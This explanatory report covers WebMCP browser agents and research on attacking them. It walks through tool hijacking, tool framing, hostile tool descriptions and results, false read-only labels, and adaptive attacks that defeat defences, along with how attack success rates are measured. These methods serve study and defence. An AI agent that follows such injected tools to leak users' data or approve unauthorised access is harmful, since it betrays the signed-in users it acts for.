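# Manipulated tools and failed consent in browser-based AI agents

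## What are browser agents, page-supplied tools and consent prompts?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user, often inside accounts where the user has already signed in. A user might ask one to reorder printer ink, move a dental appointment or pull last month's figures from a dashboard. These agents have mostly worked by clicking and typing, as a person would. Since 2025, engineers at Microsoft and Google have been developing WebMCP, a draft browser interface that lets a web page offer its own functions to an agent as tools. The agent can call each tool by name, and it chooses which to use largely based on written descriptions that the page supplies.

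That arrangement gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can alter a page's tools or their descriptions can influence what the agent does with the user's account. The usual safeguard is the consent prompt, which asks the user to approve an action or a grant of access before it happens. For example, ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website and again before it makes a purchase or deletes data, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. How much protection such a prompt can offer depends on how the agent, the browser and the page divide the work.

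### The agent's loop

A browser agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot click anything by itself, so the software around it runs a loop. The software gives the model the user's request, a record of what has happened so far, and the current state of the page as text, page structure or a screenshot. The model outputs the next action, such as pressing a button, filling in a field or calling a tool. The software carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or the agent stops to ask the user something.

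A group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, is developing WebMCP. At the group's meeting on 25 June 2026, minuted in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Khushal Sagar of Google described how Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into Google's browser, handles tools. The model receives all the available tools at every turn of the planning loop, and the agent fetches the current state again after a tool runs. The agent's tool list, the set of tools that a page shows it at a given moment, can therefore change from one turn to the next.

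Websites treat an agent's actions in a signed-in session as the user's own. When a customer logs in to a shop, the shop's server typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. An agent working in that browser sends its requests with the same cookie, so the shop records any order it places as the customer's, without anyone having to give the agent a password. OpenAI states that its site tools, the company's name for its WebMCP support, use the open page, its current state and the user's signed-in session. ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps its own logins, so a user who has signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again there. The agent can then use any account the user signs in to in that browser.

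### Origins and third-party scripts

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme (usually https), host name and port. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read pages from another. If a customer has a bank's site open in one tab and a shoe shop's in another, the shop's code cannot read the bank balance.

The shop, however, usually runs other companies' code too. Suppose it loads a script from an advertising company's server to learn which advertisements lead to sales. The browser runs this third-party script as part of the shop's page, with the shop's origin. The script can therefore read the basket, rewrite the text on the screen and submit forms as the customer. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the browser treats the script as the shop's own. If someone breaks into the advertising company's server and alters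 the file, the altered code gains the same rights on the sites that load it.

WebMCP builds on these boundaries. *Imperative API*, Google's guide for developers (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), sets out the rules for iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages. An iframe from another origin cannot register tools unless the surrounding page grants it permission. Its tools stay hidden from other origins unless the tool's author lists those origins, and the document looking for tools must also name the iframe's origin. An advertisement confined to an iframe therefore has little access to the shop's tools, but the advertising script that the shop loads directly is not subject to these restrictions. The WebMCP group knows of this gap. The agenda in its minutes of 16 April 2026 (W3C, 2026) includes an issue titled "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context", where 3P stands for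 third-party.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent can read pages from several origins into one model's input. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT can work across tabs. What an agent has read on the bank's page may still be in the model's input when the agent fills in a form on the shop's page. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, a discussion group separate from the one that drafts WebMCP, warned in its notes on the proposal that an agent could chain actions across open tabs in ways that no single site had foreseen.

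### The life of a WebMCP tool

A tool goes through four steps: registration, discovery, invocation and execution. A shop might, for example, offer a tool that lets agents look up a customer's orders.

The shop's page registers the tool by giving the browser a definition with a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema and the function to run. The input schema is a structured list of the values the tool accepts. In Klepper and Beaufort's order-lookup example, the only value is a timeframe, from today to the last six months. The page's author can also add labels, called annotations, for example to declare that the tool only reads data. For simpler cases, the author can add a few attributes to an existing HTML form without writing a script.

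*WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, lists what the browser checks when a page registers a tool. The tool's name must be unique on the page and contain 1 to 128 characters, which can only be plain letters, digits and three punctuation marks. The description must not be empty, and the browser must be able to convert the schema to a standard text format. None of these checks tests whether the description or annotations match what the function does. It is hard to see how a browser could check this reliably, since the description is free prose and the function may do much of its work on a remote server.

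In the next step, discovery, the agent asks the browser for the page's tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, description, input schema, annotations and origin, but not the function's code, so the agent has to judge the tool from those details alone. Pages often register tools a moment after loading. Klepper and Beaufort explain that, from Chrome 160, a page can signal that it has not finished registering them, and agents then wait for up to ten seconds before they read the list.

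To invoke the order-lookup tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a timeframe. The browser then executes the tool by running its function inside the page, with the customer's session and the page's current state. The result becomes part of the model's input at the next turn. A tool can therefore affect the agent twice, through its description before the call and through its result afterwards.

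A page can withdraw a tool at any time using a cancellation signal that it supplied when registering the tool. Since Chrome 153, withdrawal no longer has to cut off a call that is already running. Closing the page removes its tools. Honest sites have good reasons to change their tools in the middle of a task, so such a change is not in itself a sign of an attack. At the June meeting, the group discussed a music player whose tool for removing songs from the queue makes sense only while the queue has songs in it. Dominic Farolino of Google had pointed out that the site could withdraw the tool and register it again as needed. A shop might likewise replace its catalogue tools with checkout tools as the customer moves on.

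### How page-supplied tools differ from clicking and from MCP servers

Google uses the term "actuation" for an agent's clicking and typing. The agent works out from the page's structure or a screenshot what each button and field is for, then simulates mouse and keyboard input. A purchase may take many such steps, and Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* says the agent can misinterpret any of them. A page redesign can also break the sequence. A single tool call can replace these steps. The AI Knowledge Representation group cites early benchmarks in which WebMCP needed about 67 per cent less computation than agents that work from the visual page, but says the figure may be optimistic.

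Page-supplied tools are more reliable than actuation, but they can be harder for users to scrutinize. With actuation, the agent and the user look at the same controls. Chrome for Developers stresses that tools run visibly on the page, and many will, but OpenAI warns its users that site tools may expose functions that the page does not otherwise contain. The user then has no button or form to check the agent's actions against.

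WebMCP takes its name and its idea of a tool from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used convention by which AI applications discover and call tools, usually hosted on servers. An MCP server can run with no web page open and no user present, and it needs its own credentials. A WebMCP tool exists only while its page is open, and it uses the browser's existing login. The browser also translates the page's tools into MCP's format and handles the exchange with the agent, as Brosset of the Microsoft Edge team explains in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (2026).

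The draft specification compares a WebMCP page to an MCP server whose tools run in the browser. The AI Knowledge Representation group considers this comparison misleading, and the objection is a strong one for security. Someone has to decide to connect an application to an MCP server, which gives them a chance to ask who runs it. With WebMCP, any site can register tools as soon as the user visits it. The group also noted that WebMCP assumes the user is present at the browser but does not enforce this.

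### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. For example, an attacker could post a product review on the shoe shop's site that includes a sentence meant for agents. A customer would dismiss the sentence as odd, but a model that reads the page may act on it. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the text reaches the model through content rather than from the user.

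The weakness arises because language models receive the developer's rules, the user's request, the page contents, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. Developers can put markers around the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore commands inside them. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to ignore those commands. Security requires a rule that always holds, because attackers can search for ways around a tendency. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Today's language models have no comparable separation.

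Having the model ignore every instruction it finds on a page would not be enough either, because an agent needs many of those instructions, such as to choose a size before adding shoes to the basket or to enter the date in a certain format. This is especially true of tool descriptions, which are meant to guide the agent on when and how to call a function. An agent that disregarded them could not use the tools at all. Helpful and hostile instructions differ in whose purpose they serve, which may not be clear from the wording.

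*Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's Chromestatus notice announcing its trial of WebMCP, acknowledges that agents based on language models are susceptible to indirect prompt injection and that an exploited agent can pass sensitive information to an attacker. The notice assigns the safeguards to the agents, which leaves each agent's maker to devise its own.

### Where WebMCP stands

WebMCP grew out of a login problem. According to the AI Knowledge Representation group, Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon, was working in 2025 with an MCP server that offered thousands of tools, but MCP relied on an authorisation standard that few of the company's internal services had implemented. The browser already held users' logins, so Nahas wrote an extension that let websites expose tools from inside the page. Jason McGhee independently built something similar and also named it WebMCP. On 19 August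 2025, Kostiainen (2025), who chairs the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, proposed that the group take on WebMCP. By the end of the month, Microsoft and Google were presenting it as a joint effort. The group's new charter took effect in September.

WebMCP remains a draft, and its specification carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C's standards track. Community Groups, which anyone may join, develop early proposals, but a Working Group must adopt a text before it can become a standard. On 13 August 2026 the relevant Working Group approved the direction of a charter that would add WebMCP to its work, and Apple's representative said that WebKit, the engine of the Safari browser, opposes the proposal (W3C, *WebML WG Teleconference*, 2026). As of 20 August, the architecture and privacy reviewers had not yet responded officially and work on a threat model was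 still under way, according to the Community Group's minutes (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). Farolino named security as one of the biggest sticking points. The website-auditing company Lumar cites a version of the draft dated 24 November 2026 and still attributes it to the Community Group.

Google first offered WebMCP behind a test setting in Chrome 146, in February 2026. On 9 June, Chrome for Developers (2026) announced sign-ups for an origin trial in Chrome 149. An origin trial lets registered sites try an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time. The Chrome team planned to run the trial through Chrome 156 and estimated a general release in Chrome 157. On 26 November, however, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* still labelled the feature an origin trial, even though the page already covered changes in Chrome 160. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* lists a parallel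 trial in Edge 150, in a table checked on 5 November. Microsoft's sign-up page for that trial, *WebMCP*, gave 17 November 2026 as its expiry date, so the trial has ended unless Microsoft extended it.

Other companies are adopting WebMCP before it becomes a standard. OpenAI added site tools to the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser on 25 August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. OpenAI's version does not support tools that come only from embedded content, and at launch it excluded Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser*. Also in August, Shopify announced that WebMCP tools were live on every storefront that uses Liquid, its template language, including shops whose owners may never have heard of WebMCP. Google had announced in May that Gemini in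 Chrome would soon support WebMCP, according to Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*.

The unofficial guide also lists experimental support in Brave's assistant, Leo, and planned support, off by default, in Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses. It lists Firefox and Safari as undecided, though Safari's listing is hard to reconcile with the objection Apple's representative recorded in August. Sites don't have to wait for either browser, because the W3C now offers an official polyfill, a script that supplies a feature the browser lacks.

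## How does a manipulated tool come to be called?

A browser agent calls a manipulated tool, like any other, because the page lists it and its name and description seem to fit the task. Attackers can alter a script that a legitimate site loads, write misleading tools for a site of their own, or leave text where a legitimate tool will pick it up and return it to the model.

### Who can reach the agent

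Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied altered scripts in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*. Their attacker controls code that an honest site loads from elsewhere, such as an advertising kit or a file on a content delivery network (a service that stores scripts for many sites). This code can register new tools and interfere with existing ones. The attacker may want the agent to call a false tool, put sensitive data into that tool's inputs, or follow an altered sequence of steps while the task still appears to finish normally.

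Someone who controls such a script can already read the shop's basket and submit its forms. The tool list mainly adds access to information the agent holds. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides, assumes that an agent may have the user's personal details, browsing history and payment information, along with context from several websites. If the agent has read the customer's bank page, which the shop's scripts cannot open, the model can copy details from that page into a tool's inputs.

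Dominic Farolino of Google was less worried at the April meeting of the group that drafts WebMCP. According to the W3C minutes, Farolino argued that an agent extends the user, and that anyone who can trick the user into taking the same actions can carry out the same attack. That argument is reasonable where the harm is a single action, such as a money transfer, but weaker for leaked data. Few people would type their bank balance into a shoe shop's form, but a model may do so if a tool's description makes the balance seem relevant.

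The other two dangers do not require anyone to break into a script. Chrome for Developers (2026), in its guidance for agent developers, calls them malicious manifests and contaminated outputs. A malicious manifest is a set of tool definitions with instructions that the site itself has hidden in the names, descriptions or inputs. The user only has to visit the site with an agent running.

A tool definition can be dishonest without containing any instructions. Huang gives the example of a dress shop whose search tool takes a size and a price. If the shop adds inputs for age, pregnancy and location, the schema is still valid to the browser, and an agent that knows these details may fill them in. The shop then learns things the customer never chose to reveal.

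Contaminated outputs come from an honest site whose tool works as intended. The tool returns text that other people wrote, and one of them has included an instruction meant for agents. Chrome's example is user comments, and Huang mentions the contents of an email. The site can't avoid this by withholding the text, since a tool for reading reviews has to return reviews. Google's companion guidance for site owners, Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends labelling such tools as sources of untrusted content. An honest site has every reason to apply the label truthfully, but the label is only a request that the agent take more care with text the model will still read.

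*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes when each kind of text influences the model in ordinary MCP, where tools usually sit on servers. Tool descriptions influence the model while it plans, notes on the inputs while it fills them in, and results while it decides what to do next. Shaikh and Montaruli audited the code of twelve frameworks, the software that connects tools to models, and found no intentional defence against poisoned tools in any of them. WebMCP supplies the model with the same kinds of text, but the attacker gets in differently. Shaikh and Montaruli assume that the victim has installed a malicious server, whereas a WebMCP tool arrives with the page.

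### Hijacking and framing

In their June paper, Lee and colleagues call the manipulation of a page's tools during an agent's session "mid-session tool injection". They divide it into tool hijacking, which changes the tools the agent sees, and tool framing, which changes how the agent understands them.

In a hijacking, a false tool takes the place of a legitimate one. A script may register the false tool under the expected name before the legitimate tool is registered, or swap it in later. Tool names must be unique on a page, so two checkout tools with the same name cannot appear side by side, but the name goes to the first script to register it. The model then receives a list with a single checkout tool, under the expected name.

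The model cannot protect itself by reading carefully if the attacker copies the honest tool's description. The two entries are then identical, because the tools differ only in their code, which the list does not include. The failure happens earlier, when the browser accepts a registration without establishing who owns the name, so Lee and colleagues treat hijacking as a fault of the protocol. Their comparison of models supports this view. Newer models resisted hijacking hardly better than older ones, while resistance to framing varied widely from model to model.

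In framing, the attacker leaves the legitimate tools in place and adds another, presenting it as a proper part of the task, such as a safety check or a routine record of the transaction. The tool list is accurate in that every tool in it exists and can run. The model makes an error of interpretation when it accepts the extra tool as a necessary step.

An agent can easily mistake a hostile tool description for an honest one, because honest tools also refer to each other. A shop might reasonably tell agents to check the basket before they call the checkout tool, and a hostile description can give the same kind of instruction about the order of steps. *MCPGuard* (2025), a study of MCP servers, points out that all the tools share one reasoning context, so one tool's description can change how the model uses the rest.

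A tool's name alone can do much to persuade a model to call it. In the June tests, no model called an added tool that had a neutral name and a neutral description, but a name that sounded like ordinary office work was enough to attract calls. The paper concludes at one point that framing needs both a persuasive name and a persuasive description, which is hard to reconcile with that result. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, an August follow-up by Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), software removed the descriptions before the model saw them. The attack still went from never succeeding to succeeding in most runs as the false tool's name more closely resembled an essential step in the task. Names are difficult to remove too, because the model needs some way to tell the tools apart.

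Timing also matters, though the June results are hard to interpret. In a separate timing test, hijacking always worked when the false tool was in place before the agent started and never worked at three later points. Lee and colleagues infer that the replacement has to happen before the agent first uses the tool. But two of those later points also came before first use, so the data fit a narrower window that closes once the agent has read the tool list. In the main experiment, however, replacing the tool after the task had begun usually worked. The length of the window probably depends on how often an agent rereads the list, which Google's assistant in Chrome does at every turn. Framing has no sharp cut-off, but it becomes less effective as the task nears its end, when there are fewer steps left to attach an extra tool to.

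The distinction between the two families is useful but not absolute, because an attacker can combine them and framing also exploits a gap in the protocol. The list doesn't show which company's script supplied each description. If it did, the agent's software could treat the advertising company's advice about payments as suspect. Without that information, even a model that interprets the descriptions well has little basis for judging which ones to trust.

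### Four weaknesses in the draft

Lee and colleagues argue in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that these attacks arise from the WebMCP specification as well as from careless websites. They identify four weaknesses: WebMCP does not record who registered a tool, tools can remain after the page view they belong to ends, a tool's behaviour need not match its label, and a valid tool definition or result can contain hostile instructions.

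**The tool list does not show which script registered a tool.** The paper objects that the list carries no origin. Chrome's list now gives an origin for each tool, but this does not solve the problem, because the shop's own code and the advertising script share an origin. Lee and colleagues ran into the same limit when they added an origin tag to their prototype. The tag could identify the site but could not distinguish between scripts on it.

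*WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) let one script delete another's tools, because it included one command that cleared all of a page's existing tools before adding new ones and another that removed a tool by name. By March 2026 the standards group had agreed that nobody should be able to withdraw a tool they had not registered, according to the W3C minutes. Withdrawal now depends on a signal that the registering script supplies. This gives only partial protection, because scripts on the same page share much of their environment. In the August tests, which used a polyfill based on the draft of 17 June, every attempt to withdraw or overwrite a legitimate tool succeeded when no extra protection was in place.

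Tools from embedded pages raised a similar concern. At the March meeting, Johann Hofmann warned that an advertiser could register a tool from inside an iframe and pass it off as the shop's real checkout. The group responded with the permission rules for iframes, but those rules don't keep permitted tools separate once the agent has collected them. Khushal Sagar of Google observed in W3C's April minutes that agents will mix tools from different frames, and that neither the embedded page nor the page around it can control this.

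**Tools that remain after the view changes.** Many websites are single-page applications, which redraw the current page instead of loading a new one. When a customer moves from the basket to the delivery form, the customer sees a new page, but the browser hasn't loaded one. Lee and colleagues found that tools remain available after such a move until the page fully reloads, unless the site withdraws them. A tool from the product page can therefore still be in the list of tools when the customer is about to pay.

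Walderman and colleagues considered having sites declare their tools in a fixed file, but chose a changeable list so that developers could update tools as the application's state changed. A fixed file would have given the browser something to compare later changes against. How long tools should last is still undecided. At the June meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla said that dropping tool definitions as a user moves through a site would not be good, and the group resolved to investigate, according to W3C.

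Ordinary MCP has a related weakness. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since someone approved it. In April, Hofmann raised the same possibility for embedded pages, describing a tool that is helpful at first and later feeds the agent harmful text.

A tool's author writes its annotations and the browser does not verify them, so an attacker can mark a tool as read-only even if its function sends data to another server.

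A false read-only label can also affect whether the user is told about the call. Chrome for Developers advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise, and it tells site owners that the read-only label helps in deciding when to ask for confirmation. An agent that follows this advice literally would be less cautious because of a label the attacker wrote. It is uncertain how much the label increases the model's likelihood of choosing the tool. In the June paper by Lee and colleagues, it had a large effect in one test and almost none in another.

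**Instructions inside valid text.** A hostile description can pass the browser's checks at registration, and those checks happen before the text that a tool returns exists. An attacker can also divide the work between two tools. In some of the August tests, one tool returned text that led the agent to call a second tool, which sent the data away. The second tool had a clean description and returned a harmless result, so someone who inspected only that tool would have found nothing wrong with its wording.

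### Text that outlasts its tool

When a page withdraws a tool, the browser removes it from the list, but the tool's earlier results stay in the record that the model receives at every turn. The model can act on them just as it could when the tool was available.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a tool that returned false instructions about a bank transfer, after which the agent moved to another page. The attack succeeded in 80 per cent of runs when the tool stayed available and in 70 per cent when the browser cleared it. Clearing the tool also unexpectedly kept the agent from finishing the user's real payment in a few runs. The agent believed the false text, stopped, and asked the user to confirm a transfer that the attacker had invented, so the user would have faced a consent request based on output from a tool that no longer existed.

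Deleting the whole record would remove the hostile text, but the agent needs much of the rest, which may include the delivery address, the discount it has already applied or an order number from two pages earlier. If the record doesn't show which tool each passage came from, the software cannot easily discard one tool's results and keep the others.

### A shopping checkout

One of the four tasks Lee and colleagues used in June was an ordinary online purchase. The agent had to look at the basket, apply a discount code, and check out with a given address and payment method. The shop offered one tool for each step. Suppose a customer gives an agent this task after an intruder has altered the shop's advertising script so that it adds a false tool to the page. The table shows how much of this each party can observe.

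| Step | Customer | Shop | Browser | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page registers its tools | Sees the usual shop page | Its server sends the usual page, but the advertising script comes from another company's server | Sees valid registrations from the shop's origin, but keeps no record of which script made them | Sees nothing yet |
| The agent reads the tool list | Sees no change on the page | Its server receives no order or other request | Passes on the names, descriptions and labels without checking that they are true | Reads those details, but cannot see the code or tell who wrote it |
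| The model calls the false tool | May see that the agent is busy, but the tool needs no visible button | Its server sees nothing if the data go elsewhere | Sees a valid call and any network request that follows, but does not compare them with the label | Knows what data it supplied, but not where the data went |
| The result comes back | Sees an order confirmation if the real checkout also runs | Sees an ordinary order from a signed-in customer, or no order at all | Sees text in an acceptable form | Reads the result, but cannot confirm that it is true |

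Only the browser has access to both the tool's label and the network request, and the draft does not require it to compare them. The comparison would not be simple, because a page makes many requests of its own and several scripts may be active at once.

If the false tool has hijacked the checkout, the real tool may never run. In the June tests, the task usually stalled at its first step, which might have alerted a customer expecting a confirmation. But Lee and colleagues attribute the stalling to how they built their test tools and expect that a real attacker could avoid it. If the attacker has used framing instead, the false tool runs as an extra step before the real checkout. The customer receives the shoes and the shop receives a valid order, so neither has an obvious reason to look for a problem.

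Of the four tasks in the August study by Lee and colleagues, attackers diverted checkout most often, because a false tool could offer to do the same job as the real one. Installing a graphics driver was harder to divert. The agent had to check the current version, download the new one and run the installer, and no single false tool was a convincing substitute for any of those steps.

An agent can also buy something by mistake when no attacker is involved. Huang gives the example of a shop's tool called "finalizeCart", which might show the contents of the basket or complete the purchase. A customer who only wanted to see the total could end up with an order. Huang's slides note that this is not really a security concern, but it does make attacks harder to recognise afterwards, since an unwanted purchase may simply result from a badly chosen name.

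## How is the success of these attacks measured?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker reaches a goal. Each team chooses the goal for itself, so two teams can observe the same behaviour and publish different rates.

### Four events to count

Suppose a false tool on the shoe shop's page poses as an address check. The agent may call the tool, and the customer's details may then reach the attacker's server. The agent may also complete the customer's task by buying the shoes. Some service may record a change that the customer never asked for, such as a new delivery address. One of these events doesn't guarantee another. For example, the agent can call the tool, but the tool can fail before it sends anything.

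In their June study, Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. On their test page, the call itself sent the data, so the two events always coincided until the team turned on two simple defences. The agent then still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data got out, and the success rate fell to zero. The rate fell because the defences contained the data, even though the attack still misled the models. Lee and colleagues kept the same definition in August.

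In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured success on the service's side, using a test server that recorded each time an agent approved another company's access to an account or registered an address to receive the account's future events. An attack succeeded if the server completed one of these actions and the user's task had not authorised it. Hossen counted the requests that agents sent separately from the actions that the server completed. Otherwise, an agent that was fooled into sending a bad request would appear to have resisted the attack if the server rejected the request.

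*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 2,000 attack tests for agents that use MCP servers. It measures whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the agent's workspace after each run, for example to see whether sensitive data has changed. It checks completion of the user's own task more loosely, by searching the log for calls to the legitimate tools that the task required, so an agent that searched for research papers as asked but summarised them badly would pass.

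The success rate in a single experiment can vary several-fold depending on which event counts as success. Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to stand in for the attacker's. They classed 2,113 of 9,215 scored tests (22.9 per cent) as vulnerable. This server received a request in 742 of them (8.1 per cent of all scored tests) and received the secret itself in 255 (2.8 per cent).

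The lowest of these figures has the strongest evidence, but it probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the vulnerable tests, the agent passed the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server. That tool only logged the call and returned a dummy answer, but a real attacker's tool could have forwarded the data. In another 290, the agent read a secret file, which involves no network traffic.

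### Runs that crash and runs with the wrong label

Some runs end without a verdict because the software crashes, the service times out or the program that carries out the model's calls cannot interpret its output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded 237 such errors from their attack success rate. The overall rate would be 22.4 per cent if all of them counted as resistance and 24.9 per cent if they all counted as successful attacks. The effect was much larger for Claude Fable 5, whose rate would rise from 0.4 to 13.5 per cent if its errors counted as successful attacks. That would be unfair, because those errors came from the provider's content filter, which had blocked the request before the model answered.

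The opposite problem also occurred. One framework refused to register two tools with the same name, so in 250 tests the model never ran. The scoring still counted those tests as resistant. The framework protected the user from the attack, but the results are not evidence of the model's own resistance.

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found a more serious fault when they audited their own earlier experiment on four small open models. Their scoring program took account of whether a run contained a poisoned tool description, so an agent that did exactly what the user had authorised could count as safe in a clean run and as hijacked in a poisoned one. When they rescored the behaviour without that information, they found that 58 of 70 labels for attacks or attempted hijackings described authorised work. Three leaks of protected data and one unauthorised message remained.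 They also did not count invalid runs as resistance, which mattered because 84 of the 180 distinct requests had produced no valid result.

Comparing attacks with clean runs helps to avoid this sort of mistake. Hossen ran the same tasks with a harmless note in place of the hostile one, and in 92 such runs no agent sent a request to the sensitive part of the service. The agents evidently did not tend to approve access unprompted. Hossen also included tasks in which the user had asked for the approval. Such tasks are needed to detect a defence that blocks everything, which would score perfectly against attacks.

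### Why task completion needs a baseline

A defence that stops attacks is of little use if the agent can no longer do its job, so most teams also report a task completion rate, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task, whether or not an attack also succeeds. If the agent makes the purchase the user asked for but an attack also makes it leak the user's address, the run counts towards both the task completion rate and the attack success rate.

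Comparing task completion with a defence on and off during an attack can overstate how much the defence reduces completion if the attack itself raises it. In the August study by Lee and colleagues, agents under attack completed 66 of 80 tasks with no defence and 56 with the full defence, a difference of ten. Agents that faced no attack and had no defence completed 61, so part of that difference came from the attack, which had raised completion.

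Lee and colleagues trace the increase in completion to the checkout task, where the malicious tool's plausible name led agents through more of the purchase than they would have attempted otherwise. The effect remained when software removed the tool's description, so the name alone was responsible. An attack can also lower completion by distracting the agent. Because of both effects, Lee and colleagues insist that researchers compare completion with and without an attack.

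Measured that way, agents completed five fewer tasks out of 80 with the defence, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.48). The defence may still reduce performance, since by the usual approximation the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 7 percentage points to a loss of about 20.

In their June paper, Lee and colleagues give no completion rate for clean runs and say only that agents completed most tasks. The closest substitute is their test of a neutrally worded tool that no model called, in which agents completed 81 per cent of tasks. Under the three main attacks that used framing, agents completed between 81 and 85 per cent, so those attacks seem to have caused almost no disruption that the user could see.

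### Net Resilient Performance

Zhang and colleagues combine the two rates into a single score, which they call Net Resilient Performance:

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

Performance under attack (PUA) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a PUA of 84.33 per cent and an ASR of 37.17 per cent. Multiplying its PUA by the share of attacks that failed (0.8433 × 0.6283) gives a score of about 53 per cent, the highest of the ten models tested.

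The combined score can show when a defence loses more in completed work than it gains in security. When Zhang and colleagues added a defence that screens tool calls for risk, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 fell by about 4 percentage points, to 33.35 per cent. But the defence also blocked legitimate work, so task completion fell by about 14 points, to 70.11 per cent, and the combined score dropped to 46.73 per cent.

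NRP multiplies an agent's rate of completing tasks by its rate of resisting attacks. The result equals the share of runs in which the agent does both only if the two are unrelated, and the August results suggest that they are not. If both of GPT-5's rates cover the same runs, it could have done both in anywhere from about 47 to 63 per cent of them.

The formula also gives security and usefulness equal weight, so an agent that finishes every task but falls for half the attacks scores 50 per cent, the same as an agent that finishes half its tasks and falls for none. Most people would prefer the second agent if it had access to their bank account.

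Zhang and colleagues use completion under attack because some attacks, such as a description that advertises a malicious tool as the best available, have no equivalent in a clean run. That is a fair reason, but an attack that happens to help the agent finish also raises the agent's score. Reporting completion in clean runs alongside NRP would make this visible.

### What a small sample can show

Many of these experiments are small, partly because every run takes time and money. An attack that succeeds in all ten runs has an observed success rate of 100 per cent, but its true rate could be much lower. Hossen reports this uncertainty with exact 95 per cent confidence intervals, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

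The method allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side of the interval. If an attack's true success rate is p, the probability of ten successes in ten runs is p¹⁰. The lower end of the interval is the value of p that makes this probability 0.025, which is about 0.69. When an attack never succeeds in n runs, the upper end is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

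| Successful attacks | Test | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Hossen: access approvals, no defence | 69.2% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | Hossen: a smaller group of the same kind | 47.8% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | Lee and colleagues, August: overwriting a legitimate tool, with protection | 0% to 16.8% |
| 0 of 80 | Lee and colleagues, August: hostile descriptions, full defence | 0% to 4.5% |
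| 2 of 80 | Lee and colleagues, August: hostile tool results, full defence | 0.3% to 8.7% |

The last two intervals mostly overlap, so the counts are weak evidence that the defence handles descriptions better than results. The upper limit for "0 of 80" is still 4.5 per cent, and even a rate that low could matter because an attacker who alters a widely used script may reach thousands of agents.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and share the same underlying rate. Hossen points out that they describe how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs on a fixed set of pages, not how much it varies between websites. More runs on the same pages would narrow the intervals without showing whether the results hold on other sites. This matters in practice because Hossen found that a defensive instruction worked much better on pages that labelled the parties involved than on pages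 that did not.

The 80 runs in the August study came from four tasks, each run 20 times. Counting each task as a single observation would be too strict, but it gives a rough idea of how much less certain the result would be with four observations instead of 80. Zero successes in four is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60 per cent.

Repetition adds even less when a model always gives the same output for the same input. Ahmed and Abbas recorded 10,200 runs with models set up this way, but found that the runs contained only 180 distinct requests, built from 15 underlying situations. Every repeat of a request produced the same behaviour. Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment and got the same verdict in 93.5 per cent of tests. This is good evidence that their measurement is stable, but further repeats would teach them little about attacks they had not written.

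### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack uses text written in advance that stays the same whatever the agent does. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, observes the result and revises the attack. Most published success rates come from fixed attacks because they take few resources to run and are easy to compare across models, but real attackers have good reason to adapt.

Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker adapts to the defence than when the test uses a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested a defence with a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed benchmark, and their adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. In the August study by Lee and colleagues, the defence that had stopped all 80 fixed descriptions let through 15 of 16 from an attacker who knew the instructions given to the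 inspecting model and could see whether each attempt worked. Few real attackers would know that much, so the 15 of 16 result is closer to a worst case.

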